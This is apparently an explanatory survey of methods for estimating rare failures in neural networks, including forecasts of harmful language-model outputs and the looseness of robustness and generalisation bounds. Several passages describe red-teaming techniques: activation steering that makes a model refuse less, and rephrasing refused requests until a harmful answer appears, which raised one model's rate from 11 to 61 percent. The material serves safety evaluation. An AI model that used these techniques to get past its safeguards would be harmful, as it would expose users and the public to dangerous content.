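The Alignment Research Center replies that an estimator can have a guarantee even if it can't check each explanation. In one version of the principle, a second program tracks the training and produces the explanation as training proceeds. The estimates are then guaranteed to be accurate on average over the random choices made in training. The Center also argues that some true explanations have no short proof. For example, a training program might try many random networks and keep the one with the most unusual average output. A program that tracked this process could report it, but there might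 be no quick way to confirm it from the final weights. Allowing time for verification could multiply the computation by the number of weights, which the Center doesn't expect to be practical.

This reasonably answers the demand that every explanation be checkable, but the guarantee it describes doesn't yet exist for trained networks in general. The 2026 theorem covers only networks with random weights, and it bounds their average error, so a few networks can still have large errors. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares the Center's programme to a proof by induction, with random networks as part of the base case. The Center expects the step to trained networks to be much harder.

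*ARC's outperforming random sampling explained* notes that matching sampling is also a weak standard for very rare events. If an event has probability p, always guessing zero gives a squared error of p². The expected squared error from N samples is about p/N, so guessing zero does at least as well as sampling until N exceeds 1/p. If p is 10^−18, an estimator could match any feasible amount of sampling and still give no information about the risk. The Center aims for more than this, and in the tests by Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, the advantage over sampling grew as events became rarer.

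Assuming independence is riskier when these estimates are used to train the model. Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes a plan to train a model until its estimated rate of catastrophic behaviour is acceptably low. Training could lower the estimate by making catastrophes rarer, or by changing the model in ways the estimator misses, so the plan calls for an estimator robust to adversaries. In the example with three conditions, training might make them occur together while each stays at one in a million. The worst-case bound would still hold, but an estimate that assumed independence would be wrong.

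## Can rare extremes be forecast from ordinary samples?

Rare extremes can often be forecast roughly, but a forecast can't guarantee that the true extreme won't be worse. In the main tests on language models, researchers used between 100 and 1,000 queries to predict how risky the worst of tens of thousands would be. Most forecasts came within a factor of ten of the truth, but some missed by a factor of thousands. The forecasts use extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records.

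### The shape of a maximum

Draw n random values, keep the largest, and repeat this many times. The maxima have a distribution of their own, which shifts as n grows. The Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem concerns what happens after we correct for this by shifting and rescaling. If the distribution then settles into any fixed shape (other than a single point), that shape belongs to one of three families:

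- **Gumbel:** the chance of exceeding a high level falls roughly exponentially, as it does for the maxima of bell-shaped data.
- **Fréchet:** the chance falls only as a power of the level, so new records can beat old ones by large factors.
- **Reverse Weibull:** there is a finite limit that no value exceeds.

A forecaster can therefore fit one of these curves to the largest values in a sample and extend it past the data.

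This works well for the small network f(x1, x2) = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2). With uniform inputs, the chance that f exceeds 2 − t is about t/4 when t is small. The probability that all n draws stay below 2 − t is then (1 − t/4)^n, or about e^(−nt/4), which is a reverse Weibull curve with its limit at 2. In a sample of 1,000, the largest output is on average 0.004 below the limit, and the second largest is another 0.004 below that. Adding the gap between these two outputs to the largest one therefore estimates the worst-case value correctly on average.

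The largest output on its own is a lower bound. The corrected estimate is too high half the time and too low the other half, so it is neither an upper nor a lower bound.

The estimate can also be badly wrong. For the network that matches f except for a peak of 1,000 on a tiny square, a sample of 1,000 almost always misses the peak, and the estimate is again about 2. This is consistent with the theorem, which describes the limit as n grows but not how large n must be.

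### CLEVER and the hidden staircase

Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, used extreme value theory to estimate how much an attacker must change an image to alter its label. Suppose the correct label's score exceeds another label's score by g, and L is the local Lipschitz constant of that gap, meaning its steepest rate of change within a radius R of the image. Then no change smaller than both g/L and R can close the gap. L is difficult to find, and if the estimate is too low, the network looks more robust than it is.

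For each image, the researchers drew 500 batches of 1,024 random points nearby and recorded the steepest slope in each batch. They fitted a reverse Weibull curve to the 500 results and used its limit as L. The resulting radius is the CLEVER score. A standard statistical test accepted the fit for nearly every image, but such a test can only check the curve where there are data, and the limit lies beyond them. (Strictly, the slope of a ReLU network takes only finitely many values, so its maxima don't follow any of the three families. Large networks have so many linear regions that a smooth curve can fit anyway.)

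Attacks provide a stricter check. If an attack alters the label with a change of size d, the smallest such change is at most d, so a valid lower bound can't exceed d. On Inception-v3, an image classifier, the CLEVER score exceeded the size of a successful attack for 15 to 25 percent of images, depending on which wrong label the attack aimed for. On two other large classifiers, this happened for at most 4 percent. The score was certainly too high for all of these images, though Weng and colleagues note that the excess was fairly small. It may have been too high for others as well, because the attack doesn't always find the smallest change.

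Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, showed that the error can be much larger. His example rounds every input to one of 255 levels before passing it to an ordinary, fragile network. Rounding the input hides the gradients, as rounding the output of f did, so CLEVER treats the network as constant and gives it the highest possible score.

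CLEVER's theory excludes functions that jump, so Goodfellow also replaced the jumps with steep ramps. If a network has one input and the ramps cover a billionth of its range, there is a 99.95 percent chance that all 512,000 samples miss them. Goodfellow writes that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound," and the user cannot tell from CLEVER's result that the samples missed the ramps.

Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), who invented CLEVER, replied in the same year with *On Extensions of CLEVER*, which computes slopes as if the rounding step passed its input through unchanged. They tested this on a 121-layer image classifier, adding either coarse rounding of the colours or JPEG compression. When the target was the most likely wrong label, the average score was 0.142 for the original network, 0.102 with rounding and 0.115 with compression, so neither step made the network look more robust.

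They add that CLEVER is for evaluators who know how the network processes its input. This is a good answer for a rounding step the evaluator knows about, but it doesn't help when an unnoticed numerical problem flattens the slopes. Goodfellow's complaint was that users can't tell when this has happened. The answer also doesn't explain the excessive scores on Inception-v3, since nobody had hidden that network's gradients.

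### A straight line through the ten riskiest queries

Language models need a different measure, because the same query can produce a harmless answer today and a harmful one tomorrow. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use the elicitation probability p, the chance that one randomly sampled answer to a given query shows the behaviour in question. A query can have a measurable p even if it has never produced a bad answer in testing. Their forecast takes four steps:

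1. Measure p for each of m test queries.
2. Convert each p into a score, −log(−log p), using natural logarithms.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high.
4. Extend the line to a share of 1/n and convert the score back into a probability. This is the forecast for the riskiest of n queries.

The score can be any number, so extending the line never produces a probability above 1. The line is straight because of the Gumbel family, in which the chance of exceeding a level x is

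1 − exp(−e^(−(x − μ)/β)),

where μ and β set the position and width of the curve. For large x this is almost exactly e^(−(x − μ)/β), whose logarithm falls in a straight line.

The argument for choosing the Gumbel family over the other two is looser. Jones and colleagues treat drawing more queries as a kind of search similar to training, where the logarithm of a model's error tends to fall in proportion to the logarithm of the computation used.

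Suppose we test 1,000 queries and the ten highest scores lie exactly on a straight line. The tenth riskiest query, which marks the top 1%, has p = 0.0000001, and the riskiest has p = 0.0003, so −log p falls from 16 to 8. If the line continues, −log p for the riskiest query halves again with every further tenfold increase in the number of queries.

| Number of queries | −log p of the riskiest | Score | p of the riskiest | Source |
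|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 16 | −2.77 | 0.0000001 | Measured |
| 1,000 | 8 | −2.08 | 0.0003 | Measured |
| 10,000 | 4 | −1.39 | 0.018 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 2 | −0.69 | 0.135 | Forecast |

More than 99.9 percent of the time, an ordinary test that sampled one answer to each of the 1,000 queries would find no bad answers. The same line implies that 100,000 queries with one answer each would produce at least one bad answer slightly more than half the time, although no single query is likely to produce one. The forecast also depends on the slope of the line. If −log p shrank to 0.6 of its value at each step instead of half, the last probability in the table would be 0.03.

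### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with up to 100,000 machine-written queries for each. They made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 queries and checked them against the results for 10,000 to 90,000 other queries. They compared the method with a log-normal fit, which uses all the scores and assumes that they follow a bell curve. The table gives average errors in powers of ten, with the equivalent factor in brackets. The last row covers forecasts from 1,000 queries to as many as 500,000.

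| Quantity forecast | Straight-line tail | Log-normal fit |
|---|---|---|
| Probability for the riskiest query | 1.7 (50) | 2.4 (240) |
| Share of queries above a set probability | 0.8 (6) | 3.7 (4,500) |
| Chance of at least one bad output | 1.3 (20) | 2.5 (330) |

For the riskiest query, 72 percent of the straight-line forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. If the typical error, a factor of 50, describes the same forecasts, the other 28 percent missed by an average factor of at least 2,000. The average error fell from 2.0 powers of ten in tests with 100 queries to 1.3 in tests with 1,000.

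The direction of the errors also matters, because an underestimate gives false reassurance. The straight-line method underestimated the risk 34 percent of the time, and the log-normal fit did so 72 percent of the time. The straight-line method is safer in this respect because it tends to overestimate, but it still does not provide an upper bound on the risk.

Most of these tests measured the probability of one exact sentence, which a computer can calculate without sampling, but a model could convey the same information in many other words. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled whole answers and checked them for a key term. The average error was 0.17 powers of ten, or a factor of 1.5. The probabilities in this test were much larger, though, and assuming that the risk would not grow gave an error of 0.47 powers of ten.

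The forecasts were also tested on predicting whether an automated tester with a fixed budget would find a riskier query by writing many queries with a cheap model or fewer with an expensive one. They were right 63 percent of the time, compared with 54 percent for always choosing the option that won more often. When the two results differed by more than a factor of 100, they were right 79 percent of the time. The forecasts are therefore a useful guide to large differences but only slightly better than a fixed guess overall.

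### Sampling from a model that fails more often

Measuring a small p by repeated sampling takes many answers per query. Angell and colleagues reduce the number with importance sampling. They sample from an altered model that fails often, and then weight each answer to correct for the alteration. For k sampled answers x, the estimate is

(1/k) × sum of h(x) · p(x)/q(x),

where h(x) is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise, and p(x) and q(x) are the probabilities that the original and altered models give that answer.

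Suppose the original model answers harmfully once in 10,000 times and the altered model does so half the time, with the same mix of harmful answers. Each harmful answer then has a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. Among 500 samples from the altered model, about 250 are harmful, so the estimate is 250 × 0.0002/500 = 0.0001, which matches the original model's true rate. If we drew the 500 samples from the original model instead, there would be a 95 percent chance of seeing no harmful answers.

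Angell and colleagues make the altered model by adjusting the original's internal activations so that it refuses less, then blending it with the original to keep the two similar. Their estimates matched those from 10,000 ordinary samples while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The method needs access to the model's weights and relies on a second model to judge which answers are harmful.

Importance sampling is correct on average, but a single run can mislead. Suppose the original model gives two kinds of harmful answer, each once in 10,000 times, and the altered model gives the first kind half the time and the second once in a million times. A run of 500 samples will almost certainly miss the second kind and estimate about half the true probability of a harmful answer. The average over many runs is correct only because the second kind gets a weight of 100 on the rare occasions it appears.

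The published comparison can't rule this out for the smallest probabilities. It leaves out queries for which 10,000 ordinary samples contained no harmful answer, where the method is most needed. For one query to the model Phi-4, the estimated probability of a harmful answer is 5 × 10^−12, which is too small to confirm with any feasible amount of ordinary sampling.

### A safety ranking that depends on the number of attempts

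Repeated sampling can also change which of two models looks safer. Angell and colleagues put the same 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B and four other models. The table gives the percentage of requests that each model answered harmfully at least once.

| Model | One answer, always the likeliest next word | 10,000 random answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6 | 99.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6 | 74.0 |
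| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6 | 63.9 |
| Phi-4 | 1.0 | 27.1 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3 | 17.9 |

The researchers report that Llama-3.1-8B answers fewer requests harmfully than Qwen2.5-7B at first, but that the order reverses after 1,000 samples per request. The table alone doesn't show a reversal, because the two models are tied in the first column, but a separate test in the same paper supports the claim. With 100 random answers to each of 100 requests, Llama answered 11 percent of the requests harmfully at least once, and Qwen 17 percent. The difference is only six requests, so Llama's lower rate in this test is less certain than its later rate on the full set, which is ten percentage points higher than Qwen's. The order of the models is otherwise the same in both columns.

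A simple case shows how such a reversal can happen. Suppose model A fails one time in ten on a tenth of all requests and never on the others, while model B fails once in 10,000 times on every request. With one answer per request, A fails on 1 percent of requests and B on 0.01 percent. After 10,000 answers to each request, A has failed at least once on 10 percent of requests and B on 63 percent. B is therefore safer when someone asks once but less safe against someone who keeps trying, so a comparison of the two must specify the number of attempts.

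### Probabilities too small to sample

A related problem is estimating how often random inputs make a deterministic model produce a given output. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, call this low probability estimation. They tested estimation methods on three small transformers, with one, two and four layers, and eight kinds of random text, such as strings of Spanish words or computer code. Each method had to estimate how often a model would rank a particular token as the most likely next one. The true probabilities were between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Wu and Hilton measured them with about 4.3 billion runs for each model and type of text, but allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs.

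Two of the methods use importance sampling. They use the model's gradients to search for inputs that produce the target token, then reweight the inputs they find. Another method, quadratic logit decomposition, works without finding such an input. It splits the model's final internal state into two uncorrelated parts, then combines every first part in the sample with every second part. This turns 65,536 real states into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. The method assumes that the parts are independent, but uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other.

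Both importance sampling methods gave better estimates than the decomposition, which beat a simple bell-curve fit. Wu and Hilton still see a need for methods that don't search for inputs. For example, a model might output a cryptographic hash of its input. Finding an input that gives a particular hash is infeasible, but we can easily estimate that hash's probability by treating the output as random. The Alignment Research Center's matching sampling principle is based on a similar hope that we can use a model's structure instead of searching.

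The comparison had a weakness. Wu and Hilton scored an estimate q of a true probability p by

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1,

which is infinite when q is zero. Many estimates were zero, so the researchers first adjusted each method's outputs with a formula fitted to the true probabilities of other tokens. Nobody would know those probabilities in practice.

In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) repeated the comparison with an error measure that stays finite when an estimate is zero. Without the adjustment, importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens because the search had found nothing. The decomposition usually overestimated the probability, especially for the rarest tokens.

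They also introduced a method that divides a rare event into more common steps. For example, if a quantity has a one-in-ten chance of passing each of nine rising levels once it has passed the one before, its chance of passing all nine is one in a billion. The method starts from a sample of internal states, discards those below the current level, and copies and varies the rest until some produce the target token. Its estimates were less biased than the decomposition method's but varied more. It relies on a fitted distribution of internal states, and a poor fit in the tail caused some severe underestimates.

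Which method is better depends on how heavily each kind of error is penalized. Under Wu and Hilton's measure, an estimate ten times too low gets a penalty of 6.7 and one ten times too high gets 1.4, so the decomposition does better because it tends to overestimate. When the same estimates are scored on a logarithmic scale that counts errors in both directions equally, the new method does better on all three models. Someone checking for catastrophic failures might reasonably prefer the decomposition, even though it is less accurate on the logarithmic scale, because it is less likely to miss one.

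### What can make a forecast fail

The 3/n rule for clean random tests requires only that future inputs come independently from the tested distribution. Extending a tail also assumes that the pattern in the sample continues among inputs that nobody has drawn. Suppose one query in 50,000 contains a phrase that makes the model answer harmfully 90 percent of the time. A test of 1,000 queries has a 98 percent chance of missing the phrase, and its ten highest scores may still lie on a perfect line. But 100,000 queries have an 86 percent chance of including the phrase, and if they do, the table's forecast of 0.135 for the riskiest query will be far too low.

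A longer extrapolation leaves more room for such surprises. Jones and colleagues checked forecasts up to about a thousand times the size of the test. Widely used models receive billions of queries a day, so forecasting a single day's use from 1,000 queries would mean extrapolating at least a thousand times further than that.

The queries also have to keep coming from the same distribution, and small changes in wording can greatly change the risk. Angell and colleagues had another model rephrase 309 of the harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to defeat the safeguards. For one request to Llama-3.1-8B, rephrasing raised the estimated probability of a harmful answer from about one in eight million to 28 percent. The researchers then pooled the rephrased requests, estimated the risk for 30 percent of them, and predicted the worst cases among the rest. With a random split, however,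 nearly every request in the second group has close paraphrases in the first, so the test supports predictions for more queries of the same kind, but not for a new kind of request.

An adaptive attacker deliberately breaks this assumption. Jones and colleagues generated their queries in advance, so no query depended on how the model had answered an earlier one. A real attacker can rephrase whatever the model refuses and keep the versions that come closest to working. When Angell and colleagues picked the rephrasing with the highest estimated risk for each request, the share of requests that Llama-3.1-8B answered harmfully within 100 attempts rose from 11 to 61 percent. A forecast based on the original wording could therefore be accurate for ordinary users but far too low for this attacker.

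## When does a trend survive a loose bound?

Loose bounds prove a trend when the range of possible values at one end of the trend lies entirely above the range at the other end. Upper and lower bounds on the change itself also prove a trend if they have the same sign. If the upper and lower bounds on a value rise and fall together but the ranges at the two ends overlap, the true value probably follows the bounds, though this isn't guaranteed. A single bound whose looseness changes with the variable under study is the least reliable evidence, because the trend may come from the looseness and not from the network.

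Suppose an upper bound U is k times the true value T, where k is at least 1. Taking logarithms gives

change in log U = change in log T + change in log k.

When an upper bound U is k times the true value T, U rises and falls in proportion to T as long as k stays constant, even if k is a million. If k changes, U can rise while T falls. Calculating k requires knowing T, so anyone who wants to infer a trend in T from U needs other evidence that k is stable.

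### Two bounds on the Lipschitz constant

Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, looked for trends in the Lipschitz constant, a network's greatest steepness over its input set. Computing it exactly is NP-hard, so they tracked a lower bound and an upper bound.

The Jacobian at an input is a table of how fast each output changes with each input number. The steepness at that input is the largest factor by which the Jacobian can lengthen a small change. The largest steepness among the training examples can't exceed the Lipschitz constant, so it gives a lower bound.

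The upper bound comes from the weights. Multiplying by a layer's weight matrix W lengthens a change by at most the matrix's largest stretch, ‖W‖, and ReLU never lengthens a change. A network with L layers therefore lengthens any change by at most

‖W1‖ · ‖W2‖ · … · ‖WL‖.

Both bounds are easy to compute for the small network f(x1, x2) = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2). Its first layer multiplies the length of every input change by √2, and adding the two units together can multiply it by up to another √2. The upper bound is the product of these factors, 2, which is also the exact Lipschitz constant. The lower bound depends on the examples. It is also 2 if any example has x1 larger than |x2|, because both units are then on. If every example had x2 larger than |x1|, only the first unit would be on, and the lower bound would be √2.

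In deeper networks the product is usually loose, because successive layers seldom stretch the same direction most. Khromov and Singh first measured the looseness on a problem with two inputs, where they could check the answer. They trained a network with two hidden layers of 100 units to separate 45 points into three overlapping classes. The training data gave a lower bound of 135.8, and the upper bound was 389.1. They also measured the steepness at a million points spread across the whole input square, and the highest value was 144.2. That is still a lower bound, but a million points cover the square so densely that the constant is probably close to 144. The training data gave nearly as high a value because the network is steepest near the boundaries between classes, and some training points lie close to those boundaries.

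For ResNet50, a 50-layer image classifier, the two bounds were about 40 orders of magnitude apart. The upper bound was around 10^27 before training began. Khromov and Singh argue that the lower bound is far closer to the true value, and they tested this on the smaller ResNet18. They took the 1,000 photographs at which the network was steepest, averaged them in pairs, and measured the steepness at the averaged images. The network was steeper there than at ordinary photographs, but less than twice as steep.

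This is good evidence about inputs that resemble photographs, which are Khromov and Singh's main interest. It is much weaker evidence about the constant over all possible inputs, because a search near the data could miss a far steeper region elsewhere.

### Steepness during training

Khromov and Singh trained networks with one hidden layer on MNIST1D, a small set of one-dimensional signals modelled on handwritten digits. Both bounds grew during training. With 256 hidden units, the lower bound grew 63-fold and the upper bound 66-fold. With 65,536 units, the lower bound grew 40-fold and the upper bound 10-fold.

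These factors alone don't prove that the constant grew, because that requires the final lower bound to exceed the initial upper bound. In one run with 256 units, the lower bound rose from 0.369 to 24.2. By default, PyTorch, the software used, starts such a network with random weights that should give an upper bound of about 1.4, according to a standard estimate for random matrices. The final lower bound is about 17 times as large, so the constant certainly grew.

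With 65,536 units, the same estimate gives an initial upper bound of about 14. If the lower bound again started near 0.37, a 40-fold increase would bring it to about 15, just above the initial upper bound. The margin is so thin that growth is very likely but not quite proved. If the two bounds instead started from similar values, as Khromov and Singh describe, the growth would be certain here too.

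A change in the ratio of the upper bound to the lower bound is a rough sign that their looseness has changed. The table shows how much each bound changed in several of the experiments. The last three rows use the slopes of lines fitted to the results.

| Change | Lower bound | Upper bound | Ratio of upper to lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training, 256 units | × 63 | × 66 | × 1.05 |
| Training, 65,536 units | × 40 | × 10 | × 0.25 |
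| ResNet50, epochs 60 to 90 | × 1.2 | × 19 | × 16 |
| Doubling the depth, trained networks | × 4.1 | × 10 | × 2.5 |
| Doubling the depth, untrained networks | × 0.17 | × 1.2 | × 7 |

The ResNet50 row covers the last third of training, which was 30 passes through the data. Over that period, the upper bound grew to about 19 times its earlier value, while the lower bound rose by about a fifth. The upper bound's growth doesn't show that the network became steeper, because the two bounds are 40 orders of magnitude apart and the true constant could have risen by almost any factor, or even fallen.

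In untrained networks, the upper bound on steepness rises with depth while the lower bound falls sharply, so neither bound shows whether deeper networks are steeper or flatter. Comparisons between networks of different depths need particular care because the slack in a linear relaxation can also grow with depth.

### Steepness and width

In double descent, a network's test error falls as the network gets larger, rises to a peak, and then falls again. The peak usually comes near the interpolation threshold, the size at which the network can just fit all its training data. Khromov and Singh trained five-layer networks of increasing width on CIFAR-100, a set of small colour photographs. Both bounds on the Lipschitz constant rose until the interpolation threshold and then fell along with the test error.

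The reported lower bounds for similar networks trained on CIFAR-10 rose from 148 at width 5 to 634 at width 7 and 756 at width 10, then fell to 172 at width 20 and 106 at width 40. The paper's formula predicts a threshold between widths 11 and 12, where the number of weights passes the number of training images, 50,000.

Proving that the constant fell between widths 10 and 40 would require an upper bound below 756 at width 40, or at most 7.1 times the lower bound there. Proving that it rose from width 5 would require an upper bound at width 5 of at most 5.1 times the lower bound there. Khromov and Singh don't make this comparison and rely on the two bounds having the same shape.

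Upper and lower bounds can follow the same trend without proving that the quantity they bound follows it too. Suppose the lower bound is 100, 700 and 100 at three widths, and the upper bound is 10,000, 70,000 and 10,000. Both bounds peak at the middle width, but the true value could be 5,000 at all three widths or rise steadily from 5,000 to 7,000.

Still, such a constant would be a strange coincidence. The lower bound would have to be a factor of 50 below the true value at the first and last widths, but only a factor of 7 below it in the middle. The upper bound, which doesn't use the data at all, would have to become looser at exactly the same width. There's also some direct evidence against this. When Khromov and Singh applied a PGD attack to the CIFAR-10 training images and measured the steepness again, the lower bound rose by no more than 5 percent at any of six widths.

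The two bounds aren't fully independent, since both depend on the same weights. Doubling every weight in the last layer doubles both bounds, but it also doubles the true constant, so this kind of shared cause doesn't create a false trend. The bounds can also move separately. In another experiment, Khromov and Singh penalized the lower bound during training, and the test error improved while the upper bound hardly changed. The agreement between the bounds across widths is therefore informative.

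That agreement breaks down in some very wide networks. In networks with one hidden layer trained on MNIST1D, the upper bound seems to start rising again after its fall. Khromov and Singh suggest that this rise is linked to a second peak that sometimes appears in test error, but it could be explained just as well by the bound getting looser as width grows. With PyTorch's default starting weights, the estimated upper bound is ten times as large at width 65,536 as at width 256, even though the wider network should start out about equally steep.

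Khromov and Singh report only lower bounds for transformers, because attention layers have no finite Lipschitz constant over unrestricted inputs. These bounds also peaked and then fell as width increased, but the true value could have kept rising.

Gamba, Azizpour and Björkman (2023), in *On the Lipschitz Constant of Deep Networks and Double Descent*, separately found the same pattern. They trained two families of image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with up to 20 percent of the training labels changed at random. Their upper bound, also the product of the layers' largest stretches, peaked near the interpolation threshold.

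Their lower bound used the root mean square steepness of the training examples rather than the maximum, which can be much larger. If 99 examples have a steepness of 1 and one has a steepness of 100, the root mean square is about 10 and the maximum is 100. The root mean square is a valid lower bound on the Lipschitz constant, but it mostly measures typical steepness. It also peaked near the threshold in every combination of architecture, dataset and label noise that they tried.

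Together, the two papers make it likely that steepness near the data peaks at the interpolation threshold. Gamba and colleagues add less evidence that the constant over all inputs also peaks there, because both papers use the same upper bound.

### Extreme cases in random networks

A bound on the change itself can be very loose and still prove which way the change goes. Labatie (2019), in *Characterizing Well-Behaved vs. Pathological Deep Neural Networks*, studied ReLU networks with random starting weights and asked what happens to a signal as it passes through many layers. The size of the signal is the average squared output of a layer's units, taken over the input data. Labatie proved that after l layers

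log(final size / initial size) = −l·m + √l·s.

Here m is the average downward drift per layer, and s is a random term that averages zero over networks. If the layers are fairly wide, the theorem bounds m between two positive constants and the variance of s between two others, for any input data. It does not cover networks whose signal vanishes completely, but the chance of that is below one in 10^27 for a network with 200 layers of 100 units.

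The drift arises because each layer multiplies the signal's size by a random factor. With the standard starting weights, this factor averages 1, but if 1.2 and 0.8 are equally likely, one of each leaves 0.96 of the signal. For a factor with a small variance V, the average logarithm is about −V/2, so the drift depends on how variable the factor is. Labatie illustrated the constants with the two extremes for layers of N = 100 units.

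In the mildest case, the signal spreads evenly over all N directions and every unit passes exactly half of its squared input. The factor's variance is then 2/N², or 0.0002. In the most severe case, the whole signal lies along one direction, and each unit either passes everything or blocks everything. The variance is then about 5/N, or 0.05. Labatie's numerical values agree with these estimates:

| Constant | Mildest case | Most severe case |
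|---|---|---|
| Drift per layer, m | 0.000097 | 0.025 |
| Variance per layer | 0.0002 | 0.052 |

The two ends of each range differ by a factor of about 260, so the bounds are useless for most numerical questions. For example, a typical signal could take anywhere from 28 to about 7,100 layers to halve. After 200 layers, it could have anywhere from less than 1 percent to 98 percent of its original size.

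The direction is still certain. The average logarithm of the signal's size falls with depth because m is positive at both ends. The variance is also positive at both ends, so signal sizes in networks with different random weights spread further apart with depth. But the average size stays the same at every depth, because a few networks with very large signals offset the many with small ones. These conclusions depend only on the theorem's proof that the constants are positive, not on the exact numbers in the table.

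Comparing two widths is harder. In the severe case, drift per layer is at most about 2.5/N, where N is the number of units per layer, so a network with 200 units per layer drifts by at most 0.0125 per layer. A network with 100 units per layer might drift by as little as 0.000097, so the bounds can't prove that the wider network drifts less. They could prove it only if the wider network had at least about 26,000 units per layer, because the separation rule for rankings also applies to trends and requires that the two ranges not overlap.

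Even when bounds determine the signs of two quantities, they may also leave the sign of the difference unknown. Labatie's theorem gives the same limits for noise (a small random disturbance of the input) as for the signal. Both drifts are negative, but their difference could be anywhere from about −0.025 to 0.025 per layer, so these bounds alone don't show whether the noise shrinks faster or more slowly than the signal.

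Labatie settled a question of this kind by analysing a ratio directly instead of bounding its parts, much as differential verification does for two networks. The ratio measures the noise relative to how much the signal varies between inputs. In wide layers, ignoring small corrections, each layer multiplies the ratio by a factor between 1 and √2, so it never decreases.

A factor of √2 per layer would multiply the ratio by about 10^15 over 100 layers, but a factor of 1 would leave it unchanged, so the range doesn't show that the noise gains much. In Labatie's experiments with plain networks, the factor approached 1 as depth increased. But the noise grew exponentially with depth in networks that also used batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's input to a standard range.

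Bounds can establish the type of growth as well as its direction. For residual networks, which add each block's input to its output, Labatie proved that this ratio lies between two powers of the depth if certain quantities within the blocks stay bounded. The exponents may be far apart, but the upper limit rules out exponential growth. The lower limit proves that the noise grows relative to the signal only if its exponent is positive, and loose enough bounds within the blocks can make that exponent negative.

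### Error bounds that grow with more data

A generalisation bound is an upper limit on a network's average error on new data, calculated from its training data and weights. It usually has the form

test error ≤ training error + gap,

and it holds with high probability over the random choice of training examples. Researchers hope that such bounds will explain why large networks work well on new data, even though they have enough weights to memorise their training data. For that purpose the trend matters at least as much as the number.

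Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, checked one trend that any explanation should get right, which is that more training data reduces test error. They trained networks with five layers of 1,024 units to read handwritten digits, updating the weights after every single image. Training stopped when the right label led by a margin of at least 10 on 99 percent of the training images. They then calculated two published bounds, in which the gap is roughly

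(B·d·√h) / (γ·√n) × (product of the layers' largest stretches) × (distance from the starting weights).

B limits the size of the inputs, d is the number of layers, h is their width, γ is the margin and n is the number of training images. The second factor is the same product that Khromov and Singh used as an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant.

The bounds grew with the number of images, n, even though √n appears in their denominator. The trained weights also depend on n, and the product of the stretches grew in proportion to n, which more than cancelled the √n. The bounds grew at least as fast as n^0.68, while the measured test error fell as 1/n^0.43. With ten times as much data, the test error dropped to about 37 percent of its previous value and the bounds rose almost fivefold, so the bounds became about 13 times looser.

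These bounds are valid, since the test error lies below them, but anyone who used them as a guide would conclude that more data makes a network worse. Their trend also depends on the training settings. It was less misleading when the networks updated their weights after larger batches of images.

Older bounds based on the number of weights fall with more data, in proportion to 1/√n. That's close to the measured rate, but a bound can match a trend without explaining it. The formula gives the same rate for every network of a given size, including one trained on random labels, whose test error doesn't improve with more data. The match is therefore only weak evidence for these bounds.

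The trend in test error is easier to establish by measurement than from a theory. By Hoeffding's inequality, the error rate on 10,000 fresh examples is within about 1.5 percentage points of the true rate with 97.5 percent confidence. If one network's measured error is more than 3 points below another's, we can be 95 percent confident that its true error is also lower. This comparison uses upper and lower limits that are both close to the measured rate, whereas a generalisation bound provides only an upper limit.

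Nagarajan and Kolter trace the problem to uniform convergence, the method behind nearly all these bounds. It bounds the difference between training and test error for every network in a set, including the one that training produces. Making the set smaller tightens the bound. They constructed learning problems in which even the smallest useful set, containing only networks that training actually produces, gives an almost vacuous bound. Every network in that set has a test error of at most ε, but the best bound on the difference is still at least 1 − ε.

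A network trained on one sample can classify almost all new data correctly and still be wrong on nearly every example in another, specially related sample that was just as likely to be drawn. Uniform convergence fails because it has to cover this worst-case pairing of network and sample, even though training never produces it.

These problems are hand-built, so they don't show that uniform convergence fails for ordinary networks. Nagarajan and Kolter add that uniform convergence might still work when training includes an explicit penalty on large weights. Their measurements on ordinary networks trained to recognize digits are a better reason than the hand-built problems to distrust trends in existing bounds.

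### Bounds for language models

Some newer generalisation bounds for language models are non-vacuous, but this shows only that they meet a threshold and doesn't establish a trend. For example, *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) bounds a model's loss using a dictionary of its internal features instead of its number of weights. Loss is in bits, and the last column gives the baseline, which is the loss of a model that guesses at random among all tokens.

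| Model | Calibration size | Measured loss | Upper bound | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 32,000 | 7.37 | 20.11 | 15.62 |
| GPT-2 Small | 200,000 | 7.37 | 14.84 | 15.62 |
| Gemma-2B | 32,000 | 6.44 | 15.42 | 17.97 |
| Gemma-2B | 200,000 | 6.43 | 13.60 | 17.97 |

With the larger calibration set, both bounds are below the baseline, which guarantees with high probability that the models do better than guessing. The bound for GPT-2 Small fell by more than five bits between the first two rows while the measured loss stayed the same, so all of the improvement came from reduced slack.

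The paper also reports that the larger model needs less data for a useful bound. Gemma-2B got below its baseline with about 28,000 calibration samples, and GPT-2 Small with about 55,000. Two models are too few to establish a trend with size, especially since they differ in many other ways, including vocabulary. Gemma-2B's advantage also shrinks with more data. Its slack is 3.8 bits smaller than GPT-2 Small's with 32,000 samples, but only 0.3 bits smaller with 200,000.

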